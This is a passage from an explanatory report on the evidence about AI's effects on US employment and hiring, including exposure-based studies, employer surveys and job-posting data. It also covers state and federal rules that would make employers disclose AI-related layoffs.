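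Education is a more serious problem, especially for anyone using the study to explain graduate unemployment, because AI-exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18% to 9%. In the sample of firms they can follow only from 2021, it shrinks from 19% to 6%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

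They argue that this adjustment may remove part of the effect of AI itself, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference. A general weakness in graduate hiring explains that pattern at least as well as AI does, although few of those occupations have very low AI exposure, which limits the comparison.

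### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

Comparing companies that use AI with other companies avoids some of these problems. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American companies. It counts a company as an AI adopter if the company has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so.

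From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters showed no similar change. Comparing junior with senior jobs within each firm also gives a fall of about 9%, and this comparison excludes the effect of any problem that affected the whole company equally.

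As in the payroll study, the fall came mainly from less hiring. Junior staff at adopters left or lost their jobs less often than before. Junior employment also fell by about 7% more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. After ChatGPT came out, adopters' advertisements for junior jobs became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, but their advertisements for senior jobs did not. The evidence for this is statistically weaker.

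The adopters were unusually large, with an average of 546 employees compared with 108 at other firms, and almost a quarter were in the information industry. They might therefore have cut junior hiring after the technology boom even without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for separate trends in each industry, and the fall in junior jobs remained. They also found no sign that junior jobs at the adopters had been more sensitive to past surprises in interest rates than those at other firms.

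Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most of the adopters had advertised for an AI specialist, which weakens the main comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by tracking employment at each firm relative to the date of its first advertisement. They find that junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before that date, starts to fall about six months after it, and is 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that AI caused the fall, although the advertisement date is only a rough guide to when a company started using AI.

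Even if AI caused all of the fall, it was small compared with the whole job market. Adopters accounted for about 16% of the jobs in the sample and employed relatively few juniors, so a 9% fall in their junior jobs amounts to at most 1.4% of all junior jobs. Other firms may have hired some of the people adopters turned away. If they hired none, a 1.4% loss would be similar in size to the rise in graduate unemployment, but many junior workers are not recent graduates.

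Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that companies held back on junior hiring in anticipation of AI, before it could do the work. If those companies expected too much of AI, the fall in hiring may be temporary.

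## Whether jobs and firms exposed to AI have lost workers

Economists can study layoffs without relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs and firms that AI could affect a great deal with those it could hardly affect. Most national comparisons find little sign that AI has increased layoffs. The evidence that it has reduced hiring is stronger, but economists dispute it because demand for workers in exposed jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT came out. Oxford Economics' conclusion is therefore better supported for current workers than for job seekers.

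### How researchers measure exposure

Most studies start with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that lists the tasks in each occupation. Researchers rate how far AI can do each task and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, explains the score that Anthropic developed. In that score, a task's rating depends on whether AI could do most of it, whether it appears in records of how people use AI, and whether those people hand the whole task to AI or only get help with it.

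Each task then counts in proportion to the time it takes. An office assistant who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks rated 0.8, and the rest on tasks rated zero, has a job with an exposure of 0.2.

The share of workers counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on the score used. Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) reports that, by an older set of ratings that estimates what language models could do, 80% of American workers are in occupations where AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. By Anthropic's score, 40% of workers have jobs with no exposure, and fewer than 10% have jobs that score 0.4 or more.

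People also don't always use AI where exposure scores predict they will. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which the scores explained about half of the differences in AI use between occupations. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, compared with a predicted 61%, probably because they handle sensitive records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about twice the predicted share.

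Errors like these tend to make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose AI reduces hiring by 10% in jobs where people use it and has no effect elsewhere. If a fifth of the jobs labelled "exposed" don't use AI and a fifth of the "unexposed" ones do, hiring falls by 8% in the exposed group and 2% in the unexposed group. Researchers would then measure a gap of six percentage points instead of ten.

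### What a comparison can show

If job advertisements fall by 20% in exposed occupations and by 12% in others, researchers can attribute the eight-point difference to AI, but only if advertisements in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without it. Researchers can check this by looking at the years before ChatGPT. If the gap was already widening then, something other than generative AI was causing it.

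Over-hiring and higher interest rates are the most obvious explanations other than AI, because both hurt technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs. Comparing occupations within the same industry accounts for a slump across that industry, but not for one that affects programmers everywhere, including those at banks and hospitals.

The gap in employment between two groups also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If 100 people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the exposed jobs to the others, employment falls 10% in the first group and rises 10% in the second. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, although everyone still has a job.

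### The national mix of jobs

The Yale Budget Lab tracks how many Americans work in each occupation. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, members of the research team argue that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk.

The lab measures these changes with a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If a town goes from 40 clerks and 60 builders to 35 clerks and 65 builders, the index is 5%. In October 2025 the lab found that the national mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Rogelberg reported that unemployed people from highly exposed jobs were not taking longer to find work.

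The lab's result was much the same a year later. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale evidence is good for ruling out an upheaval, but smaller changes would be hard to detect with it. If AI pushed 500,000 people out of exposed occupations and they all found other kinds of work, the index would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

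Payroll records also show no general collapse in employment. According to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, total employment in the ADP data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

### The rise in unemployment that Oxford Economics accepted

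Oxford Economics conceded that unemployment had risen more where AI use was higher, relying on a study that the St. Louis Fed published in August 2025. In that study, Ozkan and Sullivan found a correlation of 0.57 between AI use in different occupations and the rise in unemployment from 2022 to 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Differences in AI use are therefore associated with about a third (0.57² ≈ 0.32) of the variation in how much unemployment rose.

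CFO Dive reported that unemployment rose especially steeply in computer and mathematical occupations and less in manual and personal service jobs. Ozkan and Sullivan called their findings preliminary.

Starting the comparison in 2022 is a problem because demand for technology workers was exceptionally strong then, so some rise in unemployment was likely afterwards even without AI. Ozkan acknowledged in the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI* (2026) that the figures might partly reflect a return to historical averages. But Ozkan still thought the pattern pointed to "fundamental labor market shifts, not merely cyclical fluctuations", because unemployment had risen most among recent graduates and workers in jobs exposed to AI.

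Another study using the government's household survey, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (EIG, 2025), found the opposite. According to a review by Brookings, it found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations, and this held broadly across several exposure scores. The study also found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force.

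Ozkan and Sullivan's correlation used workers' reported AI use, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag used predicted exposure. A few technology occupations can also strongly influence a correlation across occupations, but they matter less in an average across all exposed workers.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco, points out a limitation of both results. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they want. If a computer science graduate who used to wait tables can't find work as a programmer, the survey counts the graduate as an unemployed waiter. AI could therefore keep people out of programming without raising the unemployment rate among programmers.

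### Layoffs in California

Unemployment insurance claims measure layoffs more directly, because people who quit usually can't claim. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts California's new claims by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI.

An analysis of unemployment claims in California found no statewide surge in layoffs of workers exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Exposed workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in the information and professional services industries. In many of these groups, claims were still above their 2019 level in May 2026.

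AI might be expected to displace people first in these places, but technology companies had also hired too many people there. Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for layoffs that were still unusually common four years after the boom. The claims were not accelerating, however. In September 2026 the three-month average for highly exposed workers fell by 4.4%, to about 49,900 a month, when exposure was measured by what AI could do, and by 9.1%, to about 65,300, when it was measured by what people use AI for.

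### What firms report about their own staff

Central banks also ask firms whether AI has changed the size of their workforce. The answers are still employers' own accounts, but an executive has less reason to exaggerate in a survey than in a letter to shareholders.

*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) describes the New York Fed's August 2026 survey of firms in its region. The survey found that the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61% in a year, and the share of manufacturers from 26% to 51%. Among service firms using AI, the share reporting layoffs because of it rose from 1% to 4%. As a share of all service firms, that was about a sixfold rise, from 0.4% to 2.4%.

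Most firms with AI were not using it intensively, so it is too early to conclude that firms will keep their workers once they use AI for more of the work. At the typical service firm with AI, 17% of workers used it, and three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest. More than a third had retrained staff because of AI.

Firms have predicted changes in hiring somewhat better than layoffs. In 2025 nearly a quarter of service firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). A year later 15% of service firms using AI said they had done so, though the two groups aren't identical.

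The St. Louis Fed surveyed firms in its district in May 2026. About half expected AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing over the next 12 months, 18% expected to need different skills but the same number of people, and nearly 20% expected to need slightly fewer staff (*New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). One restaurant operator had already eliminated a drive-through job by using AI to take orders.

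The results are similar abroad. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov 2026) combines surveys of executives in four countries, including the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of British businesses with at least ten employees. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. In another British survey, 4% of firms using AI had reduced their headcount, according to *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Only 23% of firms used AI, so those that had reduced their headcount were about 1% of all firms.

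Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. In the US, a 0.7% fall would mean about 1.1 million fewer jobs, or 31,000 a month. That would be a serious loss, but the monthly figure is small compared with the 1.6 million people American employers dismiss each month. Employees at these firms expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

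### Did large firms stop adopting AI?

Oxford Economics expected slow change partly because AI use seemed to have levelled off at large firms. The evidence came from a Census Bureau survey that asks a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses about AI. According to Voronoi, the economist Torsten Slok pointed out that AI use had fallen by August 2025 at firms with more than 250 employees.

In contrast to that fall, AI use across firms of all sizes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

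It is hard to tell how long the dip at large firms lasted because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The change made the reported rate jump, so earlier and later figures can't be compared.

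Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms answering the new question said they used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate was 37%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment. The Census Bureau's overall rate is much lower than the New York Fed's, probably because most American businesses are very small, and a count of firms gives a shop with three employees as much weight as a bank with 30,000.

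Other surveys show AI use continuing to rise. The share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs grew from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth. The dip in 2025 was therefore a poor reason to expect slow adoption. But wider use makes the low number of layoffs more reassuring, because Oxford Economics can no longer attribute it to stalled adoption.

### How a workforce shrinks without layoffs

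An accounting firm told the St. Louis Fed that AI had let its staff handle 30% to 40% more work, which reduced its need for a planned expansion. Nobody at the firm lost a job, so neither a count of layoffs nor a comparison of the firm's headcount before and after would show the effect of AI.

Ordinary turnover lets companies reduce their workforce without layoffs. If 200 people leave an insurer with 1,000 employees each year, it has to hire 200 to stay the same size. If AI lets it hire only 150, its workforce shrinks by 5% in a year and its hiring falls by a quarter.

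Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Dallas Fed, looked for this pattern by following people's moves in and out of work in the household survey. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. Fewer people were entering these jobs straight from outside the labour force, for example from college, while the young workers already in them had become no more likely to move into unemployment. The studies of payroll records and résumés also found that young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

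Few studies have directly tested whether firms that adopt AI dismiss more people than similar firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger came closest, and found that junior staff at adopters left or lost their jobs less often than before. A Dallas Fed study from September 2026 follows individual firms, but it measures their job advertisements rather than dismissals.

### Job advertisements

Three studies by Federal Reserve economists use the same collection of online job advertisements, compiled by the data company Lightcast, and reach different conclusions.

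| Economists at | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | Industries and firms that use more or less AI, 2023 to 2025 | No fall in total advertisements |
| New York Fed | More and less exposed occupations, 2018 to 2025 | A relative fall in exposed jobs that began before ChatGPT |
| Dallas Fed | More and less exposed occupations and firms in Texas, to early 2026 | A relative fall of 8% to 9% after ChatGPT |

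Liu and Webber of the Federal Reserve Board followed more than a million firms and found that those whose past job advertisements asked for more AI skills did not later advertise fewer jobs. If the small positive relationship they found were causal, which they doubt, AI would have raised job advertisements by about 0.1% in 2025. But firms looking for AI specialists may be growing for other reasons, which could hide any loss of jobs to AI. The study also adds all of a firm's advertisements together, so ten fewer for clerks and ten more for engineers would cancel out.

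Writing in Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed economists compared occupations that score at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure of AI exposure with the rest. They found that job advertisements fell further in the exposed occupations, but the gap began to open before 2022, its trend did not clearly change when ChatGPT came out, and it stopped widening after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing people, the gap should have kept growing. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs also moved broadly together, which conflicts with the finding from payroll data that young workers did much worse.

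Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, found a clearer effect by comparing occupations within the same industry. In Texas, advertisements for an occupation fell by 5% by the end of 2023, and by about 8% by early 2025, for every additional ten percentage points of its tasks that AI could automate. National data gave similar results. Among firms that were in the data throughout, those more exposed to AI had cut their advertisements by 8% to 9% by early 2026 and had shifted towards jobs that AI is less able to do.

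The studies may conflict partly because their methods differ. When technology companies stopped hiring in 2022, they advertised fewer of their many AI-exposed jobs, which could appear in the New York comparison as a decline that started before ChatGPT. Dodini and Smith's method excludes industry-wide slumps, but their estimate could still include some of the correction after the hiring boom. For example, a bank that hired too many programmers in 2021 would also have cut back on programmers more than on tellers.

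Even if AI caused all of the decline that Dodini and Smith measured, its effect on total hiring was modest. They estimate that AI reduced job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. These figures are much smaller than 8% because the average advertised job is only about 4% automatable by their measure, so a ten-point difference is large. Estimating the total this way also requires assuming that AI had no effect on advertisements for unexposed jobs. If firms spent some of their savings on hiring other people, the total loss would be smaller.

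### How many jobs Goldman Sachs thinks are missing

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had taken over work equivalent to about 25,000 jobs a month in the past year, according to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI also created jobs where it helped people do more, because cheaper services attract more customers. After subtracting those jobs, the economists estimated a net loss of 16,000 a month, which implies that AI created about 9,000 a month.

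Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that job losses from AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. That is consistent with the estimate of 16,000 jobs lost a month, which comes to 192,000 a year, or 0.11% of a labour force of 170 million. A loss of this size would be very hard to see in national hiring data, because American employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, and 16,000 is 0.3% of that.

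The bank described AI's effect on jobs in stronger terms during the year, but its estimates of job losses did not clearly rise. In August it said that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible" but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October the bank saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology. Its June estimate of the net loss in the affected industries, 11,000 jobs a month, was lower than its April estimate.

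The bank's evidence on young workers has also changed between reports. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the bank found slightly higher unemployment among people under 30 in industries that used more AI, but that the unemployment rate of young technology workers had fallen back in line with that of other technology workers. By December the rate for young technology workers was above the industry average.

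AI has also created jobs that estimates of displacement may leave out. Goldman Sachs calculated in December that construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict, Lichtenberg reported. These jobs raise national employment but do little for unemployed workers in other fields, such as graphic design.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found. They estimate that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in late 2026, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to companies not hiring,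 rather than to layoffs.

AI probably accounts for only part of that gap. Even if it had reduced employment by 16,000 jobs a month since April 2023, the total would be about 700,000, less than half of the 1.5 million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate, although the whole labour force has been growing more slowly.

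### What reduced hiring means for the brief

Oxford Economics' main statistic, the share of layoffs attributed to AI, gives almost no information about hiring. It could stay at one in twenty, or fall to zero, even if companies used AI to replace every worker who left, instead of hiring someone new.

The productivity test covers reduced hiring as well as layoffs, because output per hour rises in both cases. Productivity growth did not speed up in 2026, so companies are unlikely to have replaced millions of workers with AI by hiring fewer people. The forecast for unemployment also still holds. Atkinson and Yamco calculated that if all the young people missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as Goldman Sachs's estimate for AI's overall effect.

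If AI mainly reduces hiring, the suspicion of AI washing is somewhat stronger, because researchers have rarely found AI causing a company to lay off thousands of people at once. But the layoffs among exposed graduates and technology workers in California are a reason not to reject every company's claim that AI caused its layoffs.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could understate the effect of reduced hiring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but even the broader rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026.

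## Rules that would make employers say whether AI caused a layoff

No American authority collects verified reasons for layoffs, so economists rely on press releases, surveys and indirect comparisons. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether automation played a part, but none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year said it had. California and Connecticut have since passed disclosure laws, and members of Congress have proposed national ones. These rules could show which jobs companies think AI has taken over, but most would still depend on the employer's word.

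### Why there is no official count

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of layoffs and discharges every month but doesn't ask employers for their reasons. It used to ask employers why they made large layoffs, with automation among the possible answers, but stopped in 2013 after budget cuts.

The Labor Department has investigated the causes of layoffs itself. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, officials could demand company records before deciding whether imports had "contributed importantly" to a layoff. The department stopped certifying new groups of workers in 2022, when its authority to do so lapsed, and no similar programme exists for AI.

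Lawmakers therefore use a private count. The *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs (2025)*, from the Office of Rep. Foushee, puts the number of jobs lost to AI-related cuts at 54,694. In New York, State Senator Michelle Hinchey justified a reporting bill by citing almost 55,000 AI layoffs, or almost 5% of all layoffs nationally (Whittaker, 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). Both totals match the tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which covers only announced cuts.

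### What employers must disclose now

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 comes closest to creating a national register of large layoffs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) summarises its rules. Employers with at least 100 full-time employees must give 60 days' notice before a closure in which 50 or more people lose their jobs, or before a mass layoff. A mass layoff means dismissing at least 500 people at one site within 30 days, or at least 50 who make up a third of its full-time staff. The employer must notify the state, the head of the local government, and the workers or their representative.

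The employer has to state where and when the cuts will happen, which jobs they affect and whether they are permanent. It doesn't have to explain why it is making them.

Many layoffs fall outside the Act. An insurer that dismisses 400 of the 3,000 people at its head office need not file a notice, because 400 is below 500 and only 13% of the staff. It also doesn't have to file one if it shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

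### New York's tick-box

New York's stricter WARN law covers private employers with 50 or more full-time employees in the state, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). A layoff of 25 people can trigger it, and employers must give 90 days' notice.

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect data on automation, and in March the department added a question to its layoff notice form. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology, according to National Law Review.

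According to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), none of the companies that filed in the first year ticked the box. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked about adopting AI. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), published in December, also reports no notices citing AI but gives no newer count of companies.

These answers may be honest. A company can adopt AI without dismissing anyone because of it, and Amazon's chief executive said publicly that its October 2025 cuts were not really driven by AI. But chance could plausibly explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box only if AI layoffs were rare. If one company in 100 should have ticked it, the chance of finding no such company among 160 was about one in five. If one in 20 should have, the chance was less than one in 3,000.

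In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, 2.4% of service firms in the region said they had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months. Many of those layoffs may have been too small to require a notice. Still, some employers may tell researchers things they would not put on a public form that names them.

Bloomberg warned that blaming AI carries "real reputational risk", in an article on the form quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). SHRM reported that the original proposal would also have required employers that blamed AI to give the dismissed workers access to training. This would help workers but give employers another reason to answer no. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

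In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers businesses operating in the state that have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. Every March they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced, hired or given different hours because of AI, and how many previously filled jobs they had left empty. The labour department would publish the combined results by industry, region and company size, which should worry employers less than a public notice about a single company.

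Hinchey's first version of the bill would also have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), she dropped the tax because supporters had no clear answer about where the money would go. Hochul had not signed the bill by late August and had until the end of the year to decide. If it becomes law, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

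### California and Connecticut

California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The law adds to the state's WARN Act, which applies to sites with at least 75 employees and layoffs of 50 or more people, regardless of their share of the staff. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must say if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. If so, it must also give the number and type of jobs, the tasks to be automated and the kind of technology. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

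Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the law's text sets no start date. California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January.

Lawmakers changed the bill considerably, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. One version applied only to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that this was nearly impossible to prove, and the committee agreed that hardly any layoff has a single cause. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that companies report when AI led them to stop hiring for a job permanently. Instead, the bill requires the state to study AI's effects on hiring by January 2028.

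A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to say in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they had laid off largely because of AI, CIO Dive reported. They would also have to report AI-related hiring and retraining, and jobs left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk. Some private companies would have to report too, and the department would publish the results, according to Built In.

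Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House of Representatives in June 2026. The proposal was still not law in early December.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The bill, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, would also add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily.

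| Measure | Who would report | When AI counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Employers planning large layoffs | Automation contributed | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut law | Employers planning large layoffs | The cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Employers planning large layoffs | AI or automation was the whole cause or a substantial part of it | Signed September 2026 |
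| New York AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all listed ones | The job loss was due fully or partly to AI | Passed June 2026, unsigned in late August |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Federal agencies, listed companies and some private ones | The layoff was largely due to AI | Before Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Employers making mass layoffs | AI was a factor | Before Congress |

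### How definitions change the answer

Under these rules, employers can report very different numbers for the same layoff. Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 clerks because software now handles some claims and it has lost customers, and managers think AI accounts for 40 of the cuts. If the insurer must count every job lost partly because of AI, it could report 100. If it must count only jobs lost mainly because of AI, it could assign a cause to each job and report 40. It could also treat the layoff as a single decision, made mainly because it lost customers, and report none.

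Survey results from workers also depend on the question asked. Gallup found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff, according to National Law Review. In the Resume Genius survey, 53% thought AI had contributed. The surveys also used different samples, which may explain part of the gap.

Definitions also determine whether job cuts made to pay for AI count as AI layoffs. In California, an insurer that dismissed clerks only to fund an AI project would not have to mention AI, because AI would not be replacing or automating their jobs. New York's wording is looser, so the insurer could argue either that it had to mention AI or that it didn't.

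### When blaming AI could break securities law

A company that falsely blames AI for layoffs may already be committing securities fraud. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against such fraud, prohibits companies from knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about facts that matter to people buying or selling their shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can bring a case, and so can shareholders who lost money because of the false statement.

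An insurer that says AI handles half its claims when the real share is 5% has made a false statement of fact. If it says only that it expects to need fewer people, shareholders who sued would have to show that managers didn't believe this or hid facts that undermined it. Federal law also protects many forecasts from shareholder lawsuits when companies include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A company's claim that it cut jobs in anticipation of AI is therefore especially hard to challenge.

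The SEC's best-known AI-washing cases were about products and services, not layoffs. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had claimed its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still required human help. That April the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were actually making by hand.

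The Presto and Nate cases are the closest to a false claim of an AI layoff, because both involved claims that AI was doing work that people still did. A layoff case would be harder to prove if the company never said how many jobs AI had replaced. In a June 2026 filing, the software company Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year. National Law Review quotes a separate statement in the filing that using AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". That statement could be true whether AI accounted for 200 of the lost jobs or 20,000.

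Securities law does much less to expose companies that hide AI's role, because they generally don't have to tell investors why they are laying people off.

### Would the answers be reliable?

Employers may not know whether AI caused a job loss. George Borrello, a New York state senator who voted against the AI Labor Information Act, wasn't sure whether it would count if a business used ChatGPT for its marketing instead of hiring someone. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them directly. If 20 programmers each get 5% more done, their company may need one fewer programmer, even though AI has not taken over anyone's job.

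Kertai accepted that the cause is clearer when a chatbot replaces customer support staff. In that case, the company can count the conversations the chatbot handles. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise national totals, but it does less to justify not asking employers at all.

Supporters argue that the state needs regular data before it can plan retraining or further laws. New York's bill would require only estimates. Even rough estimates could reveal a large increase in layoffs caused by AI if employers made similar errors every year. But employers may become more or less willing to blame AI, which could change the totals even if the number of layoffs it causes stays the same.

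A labour department could help by auditing a random sample of employers' answers, since investigating every layoff would be expensive. The old trade programme shows that officials can judge whether one cause was important without proving that it was the only one. California's labour commissioner can already examine employers' records when investigating possible violations of the state's WARN law, but SB 951 does not require audits of what employers say about AI.

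Reporting also costs money. California's employment department expected an earlier, broader version of SB 951 to cost it a one-time $1.8 million and at least $400,000 a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). In New York, a company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day, although it would have 90 days to correct the failure. The New York bill sets no specific penalty for a bad estimate, so a business with 51 employees might meet its obligation cheaply by guessing.

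Borrello suggested that the state survey employers instead. Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told senators that the government should link firms' survey answers to their hiring and wages. Palagashvili also wanted employers to add workers' occupations to the wage records they already file. Officials could then see, for example, whether insurers that adopted AI cut clerical jobs faster than similar insurers that didn't. This is better than relying on employers' explanations, because a firm is more likely to know whether it uses AI than how many jobs AI eliminated. It would still be hard to rule out other differences between the firms as the cause.

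### Which of the brief's claims the data could check

Oxford Economics' suspicion of AI washing would be easier to test if companies had to explain layoffs to both investors and the government. If a company told shareholders that AI had replaced 1,000 people but reported none to the Labor Department, it would have to explain the difference. It might have exaggerated to investors, hidden AI's role from the government or used different definitions of an AI layoff. Researchers could use such discrepancies to decide which companies to investigate, but they would need internal records to determine the cause.

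Reports from all listed companies would also give a better count than announced job cuts, because they would include layoffs that never reached the news. California's notices could help test whether AI replaced people. If an employer named the tasks it was automating and then advertised a year later for people to do them, the AI had probably not taken over the work.

The New York and Warner-Hawley bills would count jobs left unfilled, and the evidence that AI has an effect is stronger for those jobs than for layoffs. None of the measures would collect the data on sales, output and hours worked needed to test the brief's claims about weak demand or productivity.
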